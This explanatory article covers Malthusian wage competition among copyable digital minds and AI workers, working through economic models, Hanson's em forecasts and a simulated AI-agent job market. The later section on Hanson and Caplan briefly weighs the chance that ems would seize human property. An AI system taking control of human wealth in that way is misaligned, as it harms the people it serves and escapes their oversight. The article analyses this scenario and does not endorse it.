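# Malthusian competition among digital minds as a permanent end state

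## Copyable minds, subsistence and permanent states: the basic ideas

Malthusian competition among digital minds is a scenario that economists, philosophers and futurists have discussed since the 1990s. In this scenario, minds can run on computers, and the minds or their owners can make copies at will. Copies would compete for work, and their pay would fall towards the cost of keeping a copy running. Some writers also expect this competition to eliminate leisure, play and perhaps consciousness, wherever these cost more than they earn. A few think the result could last as long as civilization does. The name comes from Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834), a political economist who argued that population growth holds down workers' living standards.

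### Digital minds

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. Engineers might make one by scanning a particular human brain and simulating it, which would produce an emulation, or "em" (an "upload" in older texts). Or they might build an artificial intelligence from scratch. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared emulation to porting a program to a new machine. A programmer can port code without understanding what it does, so long as she knows the language. For a brain, the "language" is the behaviour of small units such as synapses and cells. The engineer needs a map of all the units, with their states and connections, and a good enough model of how each unit changes when its neighbours act on it, but she does not need a theory of how the whole brain thinks. This approach is not available to someone building an AI from scratch, who has no finished program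 to port.

A program can behave like a person without being an emulation. In the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from May 2026, Max Schons, who led a recent survey of the field, distinguishes the two by architecture. An emulation reproduces the system that gave rise to the behaviour, whereas a language model reproduces some human behaviour by other means. This difference affects what competition could do to such minds. An emulation starts with one person's memories, habits and motives, and Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, assumes that nobody will understand brains well enough to make more than small adjustments. The makers of an AI, by contrast, can train a different character into each new version.

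Brain emulation has so far progressed only to a partial emulation of the fruit fly. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, ran the untrained wiring diagram of a fly's brain and nerve cord (172,433 neurons) in a simulated body. The virtual fly reached 95% of the odour sources in its arenas, against 18% for a control network with shuffled connections. However, the wiring diagram lacks the brain's electrical synapses and ongoing activity. A few weeks earlier, after a wave of popular demonstrations with fly wiring, Patrick Mineault (2026) had cautioned in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". A human brain has 86 billion neurons, about half a million times as many as the fly network. Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, say that modelling a human brain is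 out of reach for now. The Allen Institute reports scientists' estimates of three to eight years for a full fly emulation and a few decades for a human one.

Copying AI systems, by contrast, is already routine. Companies load one trained model onto many machines and run many agents from it in parallel. The wage argument requires only capable workers that can be copied, whether or not they have minds.

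### Malthus's mechanism and the escape from it

Malthus described a feedback loop between wages and population. When wages rise above subsistence, the pay that just covers the cost of keeping a worker going, workers have more surviving children. Those children grow up and look for work, but the supply of land is no larger, so each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before. Wages fall until families only just replace themselves. If wages drop below that point, hunger and disease reduce the population, labour becomes scarce and pay recovers. In the resulting Malthusian equilibrium, population has grown until an additional worker earns only subsistence. A better plough or a new crop therefore makes people richer only until the population grows. Not everybody in such a society is poor, because landowners collect rent, the income that goes to the owners of scarce resources, and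 rent rises as the number of workers grows.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that Malthus was less gloomy than his reputation suggests. In the 1803 edition of his essay on population, Malthus called the prospects of easing the problem "far from being entirely disheartening". The gloomy view associated with him does fit most of the past, though. Hanson says that most humans before industry, and almost all animals ever, lived near subsistence.

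After about 1800, Malthus's loop stopped holding wages down in the industrializing countries because population did not catch up with output. Income per head is output divided by population, so it grows at roughly the growth rate of output minus the growth rate of population. If output grows by 3% a year and population by 1%, income per head grows by about 2% a year and doubles in about 35 years.

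Bostrom gives two reasons for this. First, people do not want as many children as they could support. If they did, men would donate as much as they could to sperm banks. Evolution gave humans desires that once led reliably to offspring but no longer do in a world with contraception and careers, which he calls an evolutionary disequilibrium. Second, human reproduction is slow. A couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes about 15 years to reach sexual maturity. Hanson had drawn an optimistic conclusion from this in 1994. If economic growth kept accelerating, he argued, it would soon outrun the fastest rate at which people can have babies, and wealth per head would have to rise, at least until someone invented artificial wombs or raw materials ran short.

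Copying removes the delay of raising and training a new worker. A copy of a trained lawyer can practice law immediately, with no childhood or law school to pay for. Bostrom concludes that a population of uploads could double in days or less. If it doubled every three days, it would grow a thousandfold in a month. Output could hardly keep pace, even in the em economy that Hanson imagines, which might double every few weeks. Expanding into space wouldn't solve the problem either. Bostrom notes that a civilization expanding in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources at a rate that rises only with the square of time, so exponential population growth would eventually overtake it. A state that guaranteed every upload a minimum income and let uploads copy themselves freely would quickly go bankrupt.

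The doubling time of days needs a qualification, because every copy needs hardware to run on, even if copying the software takes only moments. Hanson therefore put the limit at how fast factories can make new brains and bodies, provided that somebody pays for them. This limit replaces the time needed to bear and educate children. It slows population growth but does not keep wages up, because as long as a copy earns more than its hardware costs, someone can gain by making another. Even if most digital minds kept people's limited wish for offspring, wages might still fall, since a few willing copiers could fill a whole labour market.

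For a digital mind, subsistence means the cost of its hardware, energy and cooling. Hanson expects almost all wages of ems (brain emulations) to end up within roughly a factor of four of that cost. His ems are poor by this measure, but they need not experience hunger, sickness or physical pain, so a subsistence wage alone does not determine how their lives feel.

### Who could stop it, and what "permanent" means

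A law against unlimited copying works only where somebody can enforce it. A multipolar world, such as today's world of sovereign states, has many independent powers, none of which can set the rules for all. If one state forbids unlimited copying, its rivals can still use cheap copies and grow faster.

The opposite arrangement is a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. A world dictatorship and a democratic world republic would both be singletons. Bostrom also counts a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another, which gives outsiders a reason to join. But a government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies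 lay within reach. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, in which each party does what serves it best and everyone ends up worse off than under an enforceable agreement. They may not use that ability well, and when a singleton goes bad there is no better society to flee to or learn from.

Two terms from the theory of random processes clarify what "permanent" could mean. An absorbing state, such as extinction, is never left once entered. Bostrom suggests that a singleton might be another, "perpetually stable" if surveillance and similar technologies let it suppress every internal challenge. A metastable state lasts a very long time but has some chance of ending in each period. Farming societies, for example, dominated the world for thousands of years before industry transformed them.

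If a state has a probability *p* of ending in each century, the chance that it survives *n* centuries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and it lasts 1/*p* centuries on average. With *p* at one in a thousand, the average is 100,000 years, far longer than recorded history, but the chance of surviving a million years is only about one in 22,000. In an absorbing state, *p* is zero, so the chance of survival stays at 100% forever. Someone living in either kind of state could not tell which it was by waiting a few thousand years.

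### Three separate claims

Discussions of this scenario often fail to distinguish three claims. The wage claim is that free copying drives the pay of digital minds down to subsistence. The selection claim is that competition removes traits, activities and values that do not help their bearers compete. The permanence claim is that the resulting state never ends, or that its effects can never be undone.

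The wage claim can be true while the selection claim is false. Peasants lived near subsistence for centuries and still sang, held festivals and fell in love. Hanson's ems are a deliberate example. Competition decides which humans get copied, and favours workaholics, but the copies remain recognizably human, with friendships, romances and some leisure in virtual reality. Even Bostrom, who fears a worse outcome, grants that human-like minds might be the most efficient, if the parts of a mind work well only when each fits the others. Wages could then fall to subsistence with human nature intact. Selection requires more than low pay. Competitors must also differ, pass on their differences, and face a cheaper design that can outcompete them.

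Selection can also proceed without wages. Guive Assadi's 2023 paper *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes settlers spreading through space, where those who spend resources on anything except further expansion gradually lose ground to those who do not.

Strong selection also doesn't imply permanence. In Assadi's account of the rise of agriculture, farming fed more people per acre than foraging, so farmers tended to win fights over land, and foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. Early farmers were also more malnourished and diseased than foragers. Almost nobody would have chosen the change, yet it spread over nearly the whole world. The industrial revolution then remade the farming societies. Hanson's em era is even shorter. Extrapolating from the lengths of earlier eras, he estimates that it would last a year or two by the calendar, although an em running a thousand times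 faster than a human would live through a thousand years or more in that time.

Permanence therefore needs a separate argument, and Assadi offers two. Technology might eventually stop advancing, in which case no new revolution would change which practices win. Or competition might change the competitors' values, so that if they later gained the power to end it and choose their future, they would choose according to those changed values. Under stagnation the competition itself would continue indefinitely, whereas the changed values could persist after it ended.

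Keeping the claims separate also helps people estimate the danger more carefully. Someone who gives the wage claim a probability of 80%, the selection claim 50% if wages fall, and the permanence claim 30% if both hold should give all three together a probability of 12%. Evidence that copying is cheap affects the first estimate but hardly changes the last.

### Who stated which claim

Hanson made the wage claim in 1994, along with a mild form of the selection claim. He expected fast, cheap replication to make Darwinian evolution a strong force on human values once more, and most uploads to come to value life even when it was hard or short. He also expected total wealth to rise, and advised people to accept uploads or, at worst, tax them.

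Ten years later Bostrom took the selection claim to its extreme, with one scenario in which nobody is conscious and another in which conscious workers do nothing but drudgery. He treated both as existential disasters, losses from which civilization would not recover, and argued that if evolution does tend that way, only a singleton could prevent them. He predicted neither, and saw no strong reason for or against the supposition behind them. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) returned to the possibility that digital minds might stop being conscious because consciousness gives them no competitive advantage.

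Hanson developed the wage claim in a 2016 book, arguing that the em era would be brief but that individuals must eventually go back to being poor and adapted to their circumstances. In 2023 Assadi focused on permanence. He defined an "evolutionary future" as one that competition produces and almost no one would have chosen, which leaves open whether it would be bad. He considered three things that could prevent one: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or defence so much easier than attack that each community can ignore its rivals. In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the selection claim to the values that direct the workers instead of to the workers themselves. He asked whether, if AI did all the labour faithfully, owners who care about beauty or preventing suffering might still lose to rivals who care only about growth.

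## How free copying drives wages to the cost of running a mind

The argument that wages will fall assumes that people keep making copies as long as another copy would pay for itself. Hanson's 1994 example is a contract lawyer who has become an upload and doesn't particularly want more people like herself. Somebody offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start without her possessions, spouse or job. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living on what it could earn. She may agree even if the copy has to borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its wages. Once the first copy has found work, she can accept the same offer again. She stops only when a contract lawyer's expected pay has dropped to the lowest income at which she would want a copy to exist.

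If even a few digital minds working as lawyers are willing to copy themselves, and there are enough of them to prevent collusion over pay, lawyers' pay falls to the lowest amount any of them will accept. Many of the earlier lawyers then lose their jobs even though the total number of lawyers has risen, and a large share of those still working are copies of one person.

### A model with one scarce resource

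A small model shows how far wages fall and where the money goes. In it, an economy produces output Y from the work of L minds and a fixed supply R of some resource, such as land or energy.

Y = A·R^β·L^(1−β)

Here A stands for the level of technology, and β, a number between 0 and 1, for how much the resource matters in production. Doubling both R and L doubles output. Doubling L alone does not, because each new mind, like each new worker on Malthus's land, adds less than the one before. Employers who compete for workers pay each mind what one more mind would add to output, its marginal product:

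w = (1−β)·A·(R/L)^β

Running a mind costs c, and copying continues as long as the wage w is above c. Setting w equal to c and solving for L gives the number of minds at which copying stops:

L* = R·[(1−β)·A/c]^(1/β)

Suppose A is 10, R is 1, β is 0.5 and c is 1. With four minds, output is 20 and the wage is 2.5. The minds earn 10 in total, and the owners of the resource collect the other 10 as rent. A copy costs 1 to run and earns 2.5, so copying continues until there are 25 minds and the wage has fallen to 1. Output is then 50 and rent is 25.

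| Case | Minds | Wage | Output | Rent | Output per mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four minds, no copying | 4 | 2.5 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Free copying | 25 | 1 | 50 | 25 | 2 |
| Free copying, A doubled | 100 | 1 | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| Free copying, c halved | 100 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 1 |

Better technology raises the wage only briefly. When A doubles, each of the 25 minds earns 2, so copying becomes profitable again and continues until there are 100 minds and the wage is back at 1. Rent quadruples in the process. Output per mind settles at c/(1−β), which is 2 in this example however good the technology becomes. Cheaper hardware is worse for workers because it lowers the wage at which copying stops.

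β determines how many copies it takes to bring the wage down to 1. If β were 0.1, so that the resource hardly mattered, a single mind would earn 9, and copying would continue until there were about 3.5 billion minds and the wage had fallen to 1. People who expect natural resources to matter less in a digital economy therefore have a reason to expect a bigger population, but not a higher final wage.

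### Where the gains go

Total wealth rises even as wages fall. With four minds, running costs are 4 of the 20 units of output, which leaves a surplus of 16. The owners get 10 of that and the workers get 6. With 25 minds, running costs are 25 and the surplus is 25, all of which goes to the owners as rent. The owners have gained 15 and the original four workers have lost 6, so the owners could compensate those workers in full and still be 9 better off.

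Hanson's claim that uploads could make almost everyone richer rests on this arithmetic. He advised people to prepare by holding a mix of assets, including land, shares and stakes in firms that lend to uploads. Someone who did this could stop working and still see her income grow. People whose only asset is their labour would need compensation, and Hanson admitted that political systems have often failed to arrange it.

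Compensating the four original workers costs much less than helping every copy. Raising all 25 minds to the old wage of 2.5 would cost 37.5, more than the entire rent. Giving every mind an equal share of output would raise incomes to 2 at first, but if new copies also received a share, copying would remain profitable until there were 100 minds with an income of 1 each and no rent left to distribute. Sharing the rent protects people only if making a copy doesn't create another claim on it. Hanson noted that taxing uploads to support ordinary humans would, counted per copy, tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

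Owners of the scarce resource may gain less than the equation implies, since it gives them a fixed fraction, β, of output regardless of demand. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (Song, 2026), an unreviewed preprint written with extensive help from AI tools, presents a model in which demand varies. In that model, automation raises the rent on a fixed resource only if people spend less in total on the automated goods. If lower prices lead people to buy so much more that their total spending on those goods rises, rent falls.

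### Machines that first raise wages and then lower them

The small model leaves out humans who work alongside machines. It also fits poorly with the last two centuries, when more and better machines came with higher pay. Hanson addressed this problem in a 1998 growth model. He pointed out that a machine can replace the person whose job it takes while making everybody else's job more valuable, because each job in an economy is worth more when the others are done well. For example, software that replaces a payroll clerk makes the firm's engineers slightly more productive. Whether wages rise or fall depends on how many jobs machines have already taken.

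In the simplest version of the model in Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, output depends on labour, ordinary computers and all other capital, with exponents of 0.25, 0.02 and 0.5. Labour means humans plus any machines intelligent enough to replace them. The exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output, as if some unnamed fixed resource were limiting production. The model assumes that the human population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year, and the price of computers halves every two years. It also assumes that investors demand a constant rate of interest, that capital never wears out, and that manufacturers can instantly build enough machine workers to meet demand.

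At first hardware is so expensive that nobody builds a machine worker. World output grows by 4.3% a year, doubling every 16 years, and wages rise with output per person. But hardware prices keep falling, and eventually a machine worker becomes as good an investment as an ordinary computer. From then on investors buy whichever pays better, which ties the wage to the price of computers. Wages halve every two years, while output grows by 45% a year and doubles every 18 months. To push wages down this fast, the machine population has to grow even faster than output, by about 80% a year on these figures.

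If machines can live on less than humans can, human wages may fall below what humans need to survive. Hanson adds that income per human could still rise quickly if humans keep a constant fraction of the capital.

A second version has a continuous range of jobs, ordered by how much better humans are at them than computers. Machines take the jobs with the smallest human advantage first, then move up the range. Wages can rise for a long time before they collapse, and the change can be quick. In one case Hanson gives, machines go from doing a quarter of all job types to three quarters in four years. Wages could keep rising only if the human advantage grows without limit towards the top of the range, and grows fast enough.

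The wage path deserves more confidence than the growth rates because it follows from investors' freedom to choose between two kinds of machine, whereas the 45% growth rate depends on hardware prices halving every two years indefinitely. Small changes to the model can also change growth greatly. When Hanson let technology improve with production experience, reducing the human share from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 the equations had no steady growth path. He also cited his own projection from historical trends, which put the start of such rapid growth at around 2025, with large uncertainties, but the world economy has not begun to double every year or two.

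### Three ages and the factor in short supply

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, places the same story in a longer history based on what was scarce in each period. In the Malthusian age, land (T) was scarce, and output depended on land and labour: Y = A·F(T, L). In the industrial age, capital replaced land: Y = A·F(K, L). Factories and machines could multiply quickly while the number of workers grew slowly, so labour became the scarce factor. Output in the advanced countries rose about twentyfold, and wages rose with it.

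The third age begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive work people do. Korinek assumes that robots soon do the physical work too. Output becomes Y = A·F(K, L + M), where M stands for machines that can replace workers one for one. Because M is added to L, each new machine affects wages as another worker would. The economy can again produce more labour, as it could before industrialisation.

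Korinek and Donghyun Suh have also simulated how the change might unfold. If AI can do every human task within 20 years, wages grow at first, then collapse before automation is complete, while output growth settles at 18% a year. If it takes five years, wages begin to collapse in the third. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large block of tasks but never automates the rest. Wages collapse, then recover as capital accumulates and the people who can do the remaining tasks become scarce again. Wages therefore stay low only if machines can do nearly everything, but a temporary collapse can look the same for some years.

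In Korinek's third age nothing is in fixed supply, at least at first, so output can grow without limit. But he expects some factors to remain scarce. Land, raw materials and energy may become expensive relative to computers and human labour, and matter may eventually be the only factor that nobody can reproduce. An economy that reached this point would look like the Malthusian economy, with digital minds in place of farm workers.

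In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy where no resource is ever in short supply, computing power keeps growing, and AGI can use it to do any kind of work. In the limit, output rises in proportion to computing power, so an extra worker adds as much as the one before. A person's wage settles at the value of the computing power it would take to do the same work. The wage stays above zero because employing a person frees computing power for other uses.

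This is harsher for a digital mind than for a human, because the mind's work is worth exactly what its computing power would earn elsewhere, and it must pay that amount to run. It has nothing left after paying for its hardware in either model. In the small model, copying pushes the wage down to a given running cost, while in Restrepo's economy the price of computing power adjusts until it equals the value of what the computing can produce.

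Humans do better than digital minds because they don't need to rent computers to run on. Restrepo argues that their total wages would end up at least as high as before AGI. If a small group of workers withdrew to a zone without AGI and worked in the old way, they would produce as much as they did before. A competitive economy already arranges work to maximise output, so their withdrawal cannot raise the total. Their wages outside the zone must therefore be worth at least as much as their output inside it.

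Restrepo concedes that this argument fails if production also needs other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete for them with the AGI economy. In the small model, for example, the four original workers can go back to earning 2.5 each only if they have the resource to work with, and the resource now has a higher price. If they own it, their joint income rises from 20 to 29, with 25 from rent and 4 from wages. This agrees with Restrepo's further point that wages plus the returns to land and other scarce factors would still rise. Workers benefit from that rise only if they also own those factors.

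Even where wages hold up, labour's share of income may vanish. Restrepo puts the computing power of a human brain at 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second and cites an estimate of 10^54 for what civilization might eventually build. Eight billion brains would be a negligible fraction of that. But labour's share can fall without wages falling, so evidence about the share alone cannot settle the wage claim. In a 2022 result cited in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), Ray and Mookherjee described an economy in which labour's share goes to zero while real wages rise without bound.

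### Objections

Humans with rare talent stay well paid because nobody can produce a second great surgeon on demand, but a digital mind with such talent can be copied. *The Age of Em*, in a passage Econlib reprinted in 2016, argues that the most skilled ems can therefore be as plentiful as any others, so most of the extra pay for being clever or healthy disappears and only the cost of training for a particular task still raises wages. Lawyers and janitors would cost nearly the same to hire in an em economy, so employers would hire a higher proportion of lawyers than they do today.

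Some jobs may stay human because customers want a human priest or therapist, or will pay to watch human dancers. Hanson's 1998 model includes a variant with such jobs, in which human labour keeps a share of 0.05. The economy then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages rise with world output. Restrepo, however, thinks that enough computing power could make up for a missing human touch, so the cost of that computing sets a ceiling on human pay. Physical work may protect human workers better. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) starts from the observation that movement and handling objects are much harder for computers than mathematics. If essential physical tasks need enough computing power, humans could keep them for a long time, or for good if computing power stops growing. These jobs slow the fall of human wages but don't help digital minds, which still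 compete with one another for all other work.

Comparative advantage doesn't keep wages from falling either. Under this principle, two parties gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything, but the principle doesn't determine how large the gain is. Korinek's example is the horse, which still has a comparative advantage over humans at some things, although the combustion engine destroyed most of the horse's economic value.

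A second way out would be for the supplier to limit copying. If one copy clan, the group of all copies descended from one original mind, were the only source of workers in the small model, it would earn most by stopping at about six copies, with a wage of 2, twice the running cost. With two clans, each choosing its numbers in view of the other's, the wage would fall to 1.33, and with ten it would be 1.05. Hanson expected some clans to centralize their decisions about copying for this reason, and to charge more than running costs to recover what they had spent on training, as software firms do. But if pay in a trade rises above running cost plus the cost of learning the trade, outsiders can borrow money, make copies and train them for it. The clan must also prevent theft, since a pirate with one stolen copy could make millions more. Whether all the clans could agree on a limit depends on whether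 they could enforce it.

One objection is that technology might improve faster than minds can be copied. In the small model, the wage grows at the rate of technical progress minus β times the growth rate of the population. With β at 0.5, progress of 3% a year holds wages steady if the number of minds grows by 6%. If factories can double the number of minds every year, technology would have to improve by 41% a year to stop wages from falling. Such progress might happen for a time, but rapid growth would also build more chip factories and power stations, which would make room for more minds. The objection has more force early on, when hardware is scarce. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at 10^21 operations per second. Given his range of estimates for the brain, that could run between a thousand and a million human-sized minds, far too few to flood the world's labour market.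 He finds that total human wages rise throughout the transition while computing power is the bottleneck, though workers in newly automated tasks lose ground for a while. A shortage of hardware could therefore keep wages well above running costs for years after the first copyable worker appears.

Competition lowers the price of a mind's work whether the mind is owned or free, although an owned mind receives no wage and a free one can refuse to be copied for low pay. The two cases are alike in Hanson's 1998 model because whoever paid for the machine gets the money back from its work, either as the owner or as a lender. If 25 owners each have one mind, competition leaves each of them with 1 in revenue and 1 in costs. Freedom can change the level at which copying stops. If all the minds were free and insisted on a wage of 1.5, the wage would stay there and there would be only about 11 of them,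 whereas owners would keep copying until revenue only covered costs. Free minds can therefore keep pay above running costs only if none of them will accept being copied for less and no owned minds compete for the same jobs.

Malthus's model may fit digital minds even though his predictions for humans failed. In an Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan called the model "a colossal failure for centuries" for biological humans, but still thought it would fit minds that anybody can copy. His argument is fair, since the model failed when births stopped responding to higher pay, and factories would respond. The same reasoning limits what recent wage data can show. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that the fall in labour's share of income accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They expect further automation to raise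 wages in all twelve industrialized countries they studied. But their wage-maximizing labour share depends on the amount of capital per worker, which copying would change by adding workers at will. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI also raises wages while lowering labour's share, as long as AI and human labour are not too easily interchangeable. Perfect copies of workers would not meet that condition.

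Malthus's failure is weak evidence against the wage claim, for the reason given in the reply. But that reason is not evidence for the claim, and no economy has ever had workers who could do every job and be copied by anyone.

### A simulated labour market for AI agents

The nearest thing to an experiment is AI-Work, a simulated gig market that Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026) describe in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*. Its agents are programs based on language models, and in each round an agent either bids for work or trains a skill. The platform awards jobs by a formula that weights price at 0.4 and reputation at 0.6, with some random noise. Good work raises an agent's reputation, which improves its chances of getting more jobs.

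In one experiment, eight language models from 2025 competed with two simple fixed strategies for 100 rounds. Each round offered 16 jobs, and each agent could win at most three. The most successful model, GPT-OSS-120B, undercut everyone and took 15.0% of the market, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the client's budget. GPT-5 took nearly as much, 14.2%, with higher winning bids that averaged 74%.

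In another experiment, Chiu and colleagues varied whether agents could see the previous round's winning prices. When the platform published them, agents undercut one another, and late in the run the average winning bid was 61% of the budget, compared with 71% when prices were secret. Publishing prices lowered winning bids under every alternative set of rules the researchers tried. On average, agents also trained less when prices were published, though this effect was less consistent.

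These results show that language models will bid down their own pay without being told to. The simulation doesn't test whether pay falls to the cost of running the agent, because it has no such cost. It also keeps the number of agents fixed, so high earnings never attract new copies. With free copying and a running cost of zero, the wage model predicts pay close to zero, but bids stayed far above that, probably because of reputation and the limit on jobs. The effect of published prices isn't unique to AI, since Chiu and colleagues note that open auctions also depress pay among human freelancers. They describe their market as a testbed and warn against reading the numbers as forecasts.

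The simulation allows one form of copying, in that an agent can work on several jobs at once. Chiu and colleagues studied this with 100 agents that acted at random. The more jobs each agent could hold, the more of the work went to those with the best reputations. With only one type of skill in the market, a single agent could take over almost the whole market, much as copies of one lawyer fill the profession in Hanson's example. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one party gets everything, was then 0.70. With 64 types of skill it fell to 0.24, because agents could build separate reputations in different niches.

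## The view that a subsistence economy is the likely outcome

Robin Hanson has argued since 1994 that copyable workers would bring back a subsistence economy, and that most of its inhabitants would be content to live in it. Besides forecasting that wages would fall, he reasoned from Darwinian selection about which minds would fill such an economy and what they would want.

### Selection at the speed of copying

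Hanson argued that if children inherit their parents' values, a species should, over enough generations, come to hold whatever values sustain the largest population its technology allows. He attributed the small families of rich countries to an environment that has changed too fast for selection to keep up, as Bostrom later did. Groups that value large families could still take over in the long run. Hanson cited the Hutterites, an American religious group that averaged nine children per family for a century.

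Copying would speed up selection for values that lead minds to multiply. If one mind in a million has values that make its line keep doubling, while everyone else's numbers stay constant, its copies will make up half the population after 20 doublings. That would take 400 years for a human group that doubles every 20 years, but less than two years for a digital mind that doubles every month. Copies also take on the original's values more reliably than children take on their parents', so teachers and fashions have less chance to change those values along the way.

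As wages fell, most people would refuse to make copies that had to live on so little. The population would become copies of a few capable people who value life even when it is hard. Investors would speed this up, because lenders who paid for copies would want their money back and so would look for people with "the most extreme and pliable values". Hanson also thought an experimenter could try to get such values by drugging or torturing a mind, noting the effect, then restoring the saved copy and trying something else. He did not advocate this, and suspected that ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary, but he expected somebody to do it if it worked.

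Selection favours the line of copies that earns the highest long-term return on everything it buys, including training and rest. Leisure therefore survives to the extent that it earns back what it costs. A mind that makes copies for the sake of it spends money that its rivals invest, so its line ends up with a smaller share of the wealth and then of the population. A mind that is reluctant to copy itself also loses in the long run.

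Attitudes to death would change for the same reason. Suppose a copy costs 1 to make, and one copy in ten earns 20 while the other nine earn nothing and lose their hardware. Ten copies then cost 10 and bring in 20. A mind that thinks of the nine failures as deaths will refuse these terms, but one that thinks of them as no worse than forgetting a drunken party will accept repeatedly, and its line of copies will grow.

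### From premises to daily life

*The Age of Em* expanded the essay into a forecast of a whole society. Hanson assumed that emulations are cheap, then applied standard findings from physics, economics and other fields to one part of life after another. He usually assumed competitive markets with little regulation. He also assumed that engineers can make only small "tweaks" to an emulation's mind, and that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrive. These last two assumptions rest on the idea that human-level intelligence is hard to understand, which Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) identifies as the most uncertain idea in the book. If engineers did understand it, they could redesign emulations or do without them.

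If employers can copy anyone, they will copy the best workers. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive copy clans, whose members would be about as exceptional by today's standards as Olympic gold medallists or heads of state. He guesses from present-day research on productive workers that these members would tend to be married, religious, conscientious, agreeable and early risers, and that they might work 12 hours a day. Such long hours have a precedent, since men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850.

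"Spurs", copies that start at the beginning of a workday and end or retire by its close, would do most of the work. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). A hospital saves a surgeon's state after a good night's sleep. A copy performs surgery until it tires, then the hospital deletes it and starts another from the same saved state, so it never pays for a second night's sleep. Hanson estimates that spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three. But whatever a spur learns on the job is lost when it ends, so employers would still want longer-lived workers for jobs that reward experience.

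Ems could also run at different speeds. Between about a millionth of human speed and a million times human speed, the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed. An hour of thought therefore costs about the same at any speed in that range, but a faster em can coordinate more tasks in a day, which makes speed useful for managers. Hanson expects the typical working em to run about a thousand times faster than a human. Ems at very different speeds would find it hard to talk to each other, so they would settle into a few standard speeds, which would become something like social classes, with the fastest at the top.

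Hanson thinks an em's mind would become too inflexible to compete with younger ones after a few centuries of experience, but the em could retire cheaply by running slowly. Suppose that running at human speed costs $100 a year, and that a retired em has $10 in savings earning 1% interest. The ten cents of interest each year would run her at a thousandth of human speed indefinitely. Alexander points out that she would then experience about one week every 20 years. But Hanson expects the em era to last only a year or two, so she would experience less than a day of it, and her savings might not protect her from whatever came next.

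Humans would be in a similar position. They would begin the era owning everything the em economy grew out of, and would live on the returns. Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague and critic, argued in his Econlib review that it makes no sense to call such people marginalized, since they would be fabulously rich and ultimately in charge. He also doubted they would keep their wealth and control. If each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, and about 100 em generations passed in a calendar year, the chance of a seizure within a year would be about 40%.

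Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he had offered "a reasonable hope" and no guarantee. He hopes that ems would rely on the same laws as humans to protect their own savings, and so would hesitate to weaken those laws. This reduces the risk in any one generation but doesn't answer Caplan's argument, because a small risk still adds up when history runs a thousand times faster.

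Hanson and Caplan also disagree about how fast the economy would grow. Hanson estimates that it would double about every month, based partly on how quickly factories can produce their own mass in machines and partly on the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry. Caplan, in a rejoinder on Econlib, gave monthly doubling a chance of one in a million even if ems exist, because each increase in speed would run into new shortages and regulations. Wages could fall to subsistence at either pace, but the growth rate matters more to humans living on their investments and to anyone who expects the em era to be over in a year or two.

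### A brief exception

Hanson thinks the present era is the exception that needs explaining. In his essay "This is the Dreamtime", which he later revisited on Overcoming Bias, he pointed out that humanity's distant ancestors lived in a fragmented world with slow growth, incomes close to subsistence, and behaviour well adapted to survival. He expects its distant descendants to live in a similar world. He called the present a dream time because people now have enough wealth to cushion their mistakes, so they can live long and happily while acting on false beliefs or on values that do nothing for their survival.

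In the book, Hanson also argues from history. Farming required hard work and strict discipline that foragers had never needed, and cultural pressure forced people to accept them. Wealth has since relaxed that pressure, and people in rich countries have returned to some of the foragers' ways. Hanson concludes that individuals must eventually become poor and well adapted again. This follows if values are heritable and nothing stops the fastest-growing lines from taking over. The Hutterites are better evidence for the first condition than for the second, because nobody has yet had a reason to limit their growth.

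About 15 years after the dream-time essay, Hanson decided he had stopped thinking too soon. He had noticed that selection was weak, but had not asked what that would do to a civilization over time, or how painful it would be to restore strong selection. He now calls the problem cultural drift. *Our Big Oops* compares a culture to a car that stays on the road only if the driver's corrections keep up with the bends. A culture's corrections come from selection among many competing variants. Three centuries ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. War, famine or disease destroyed those that adopted habits that did not work, and their neighbours took their place. Today a single elite culture dominates the world, activists change its norms quickly, and cultures almost never die.

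Firms and technologies still face strong competition, and Hanson thinks they are doing well. He worries about norms that individuals cannot easily change, especially norms about how many children to have. If present trends continue, he expects world population and the economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups such as the Amish, whose numbers double about every 20 years, would become dominant in a few centuries. They might then grow rich, and their norms might drift too. In the heading to another post, Hanson warns that civilizations may keep "falling and rising indefinitely".

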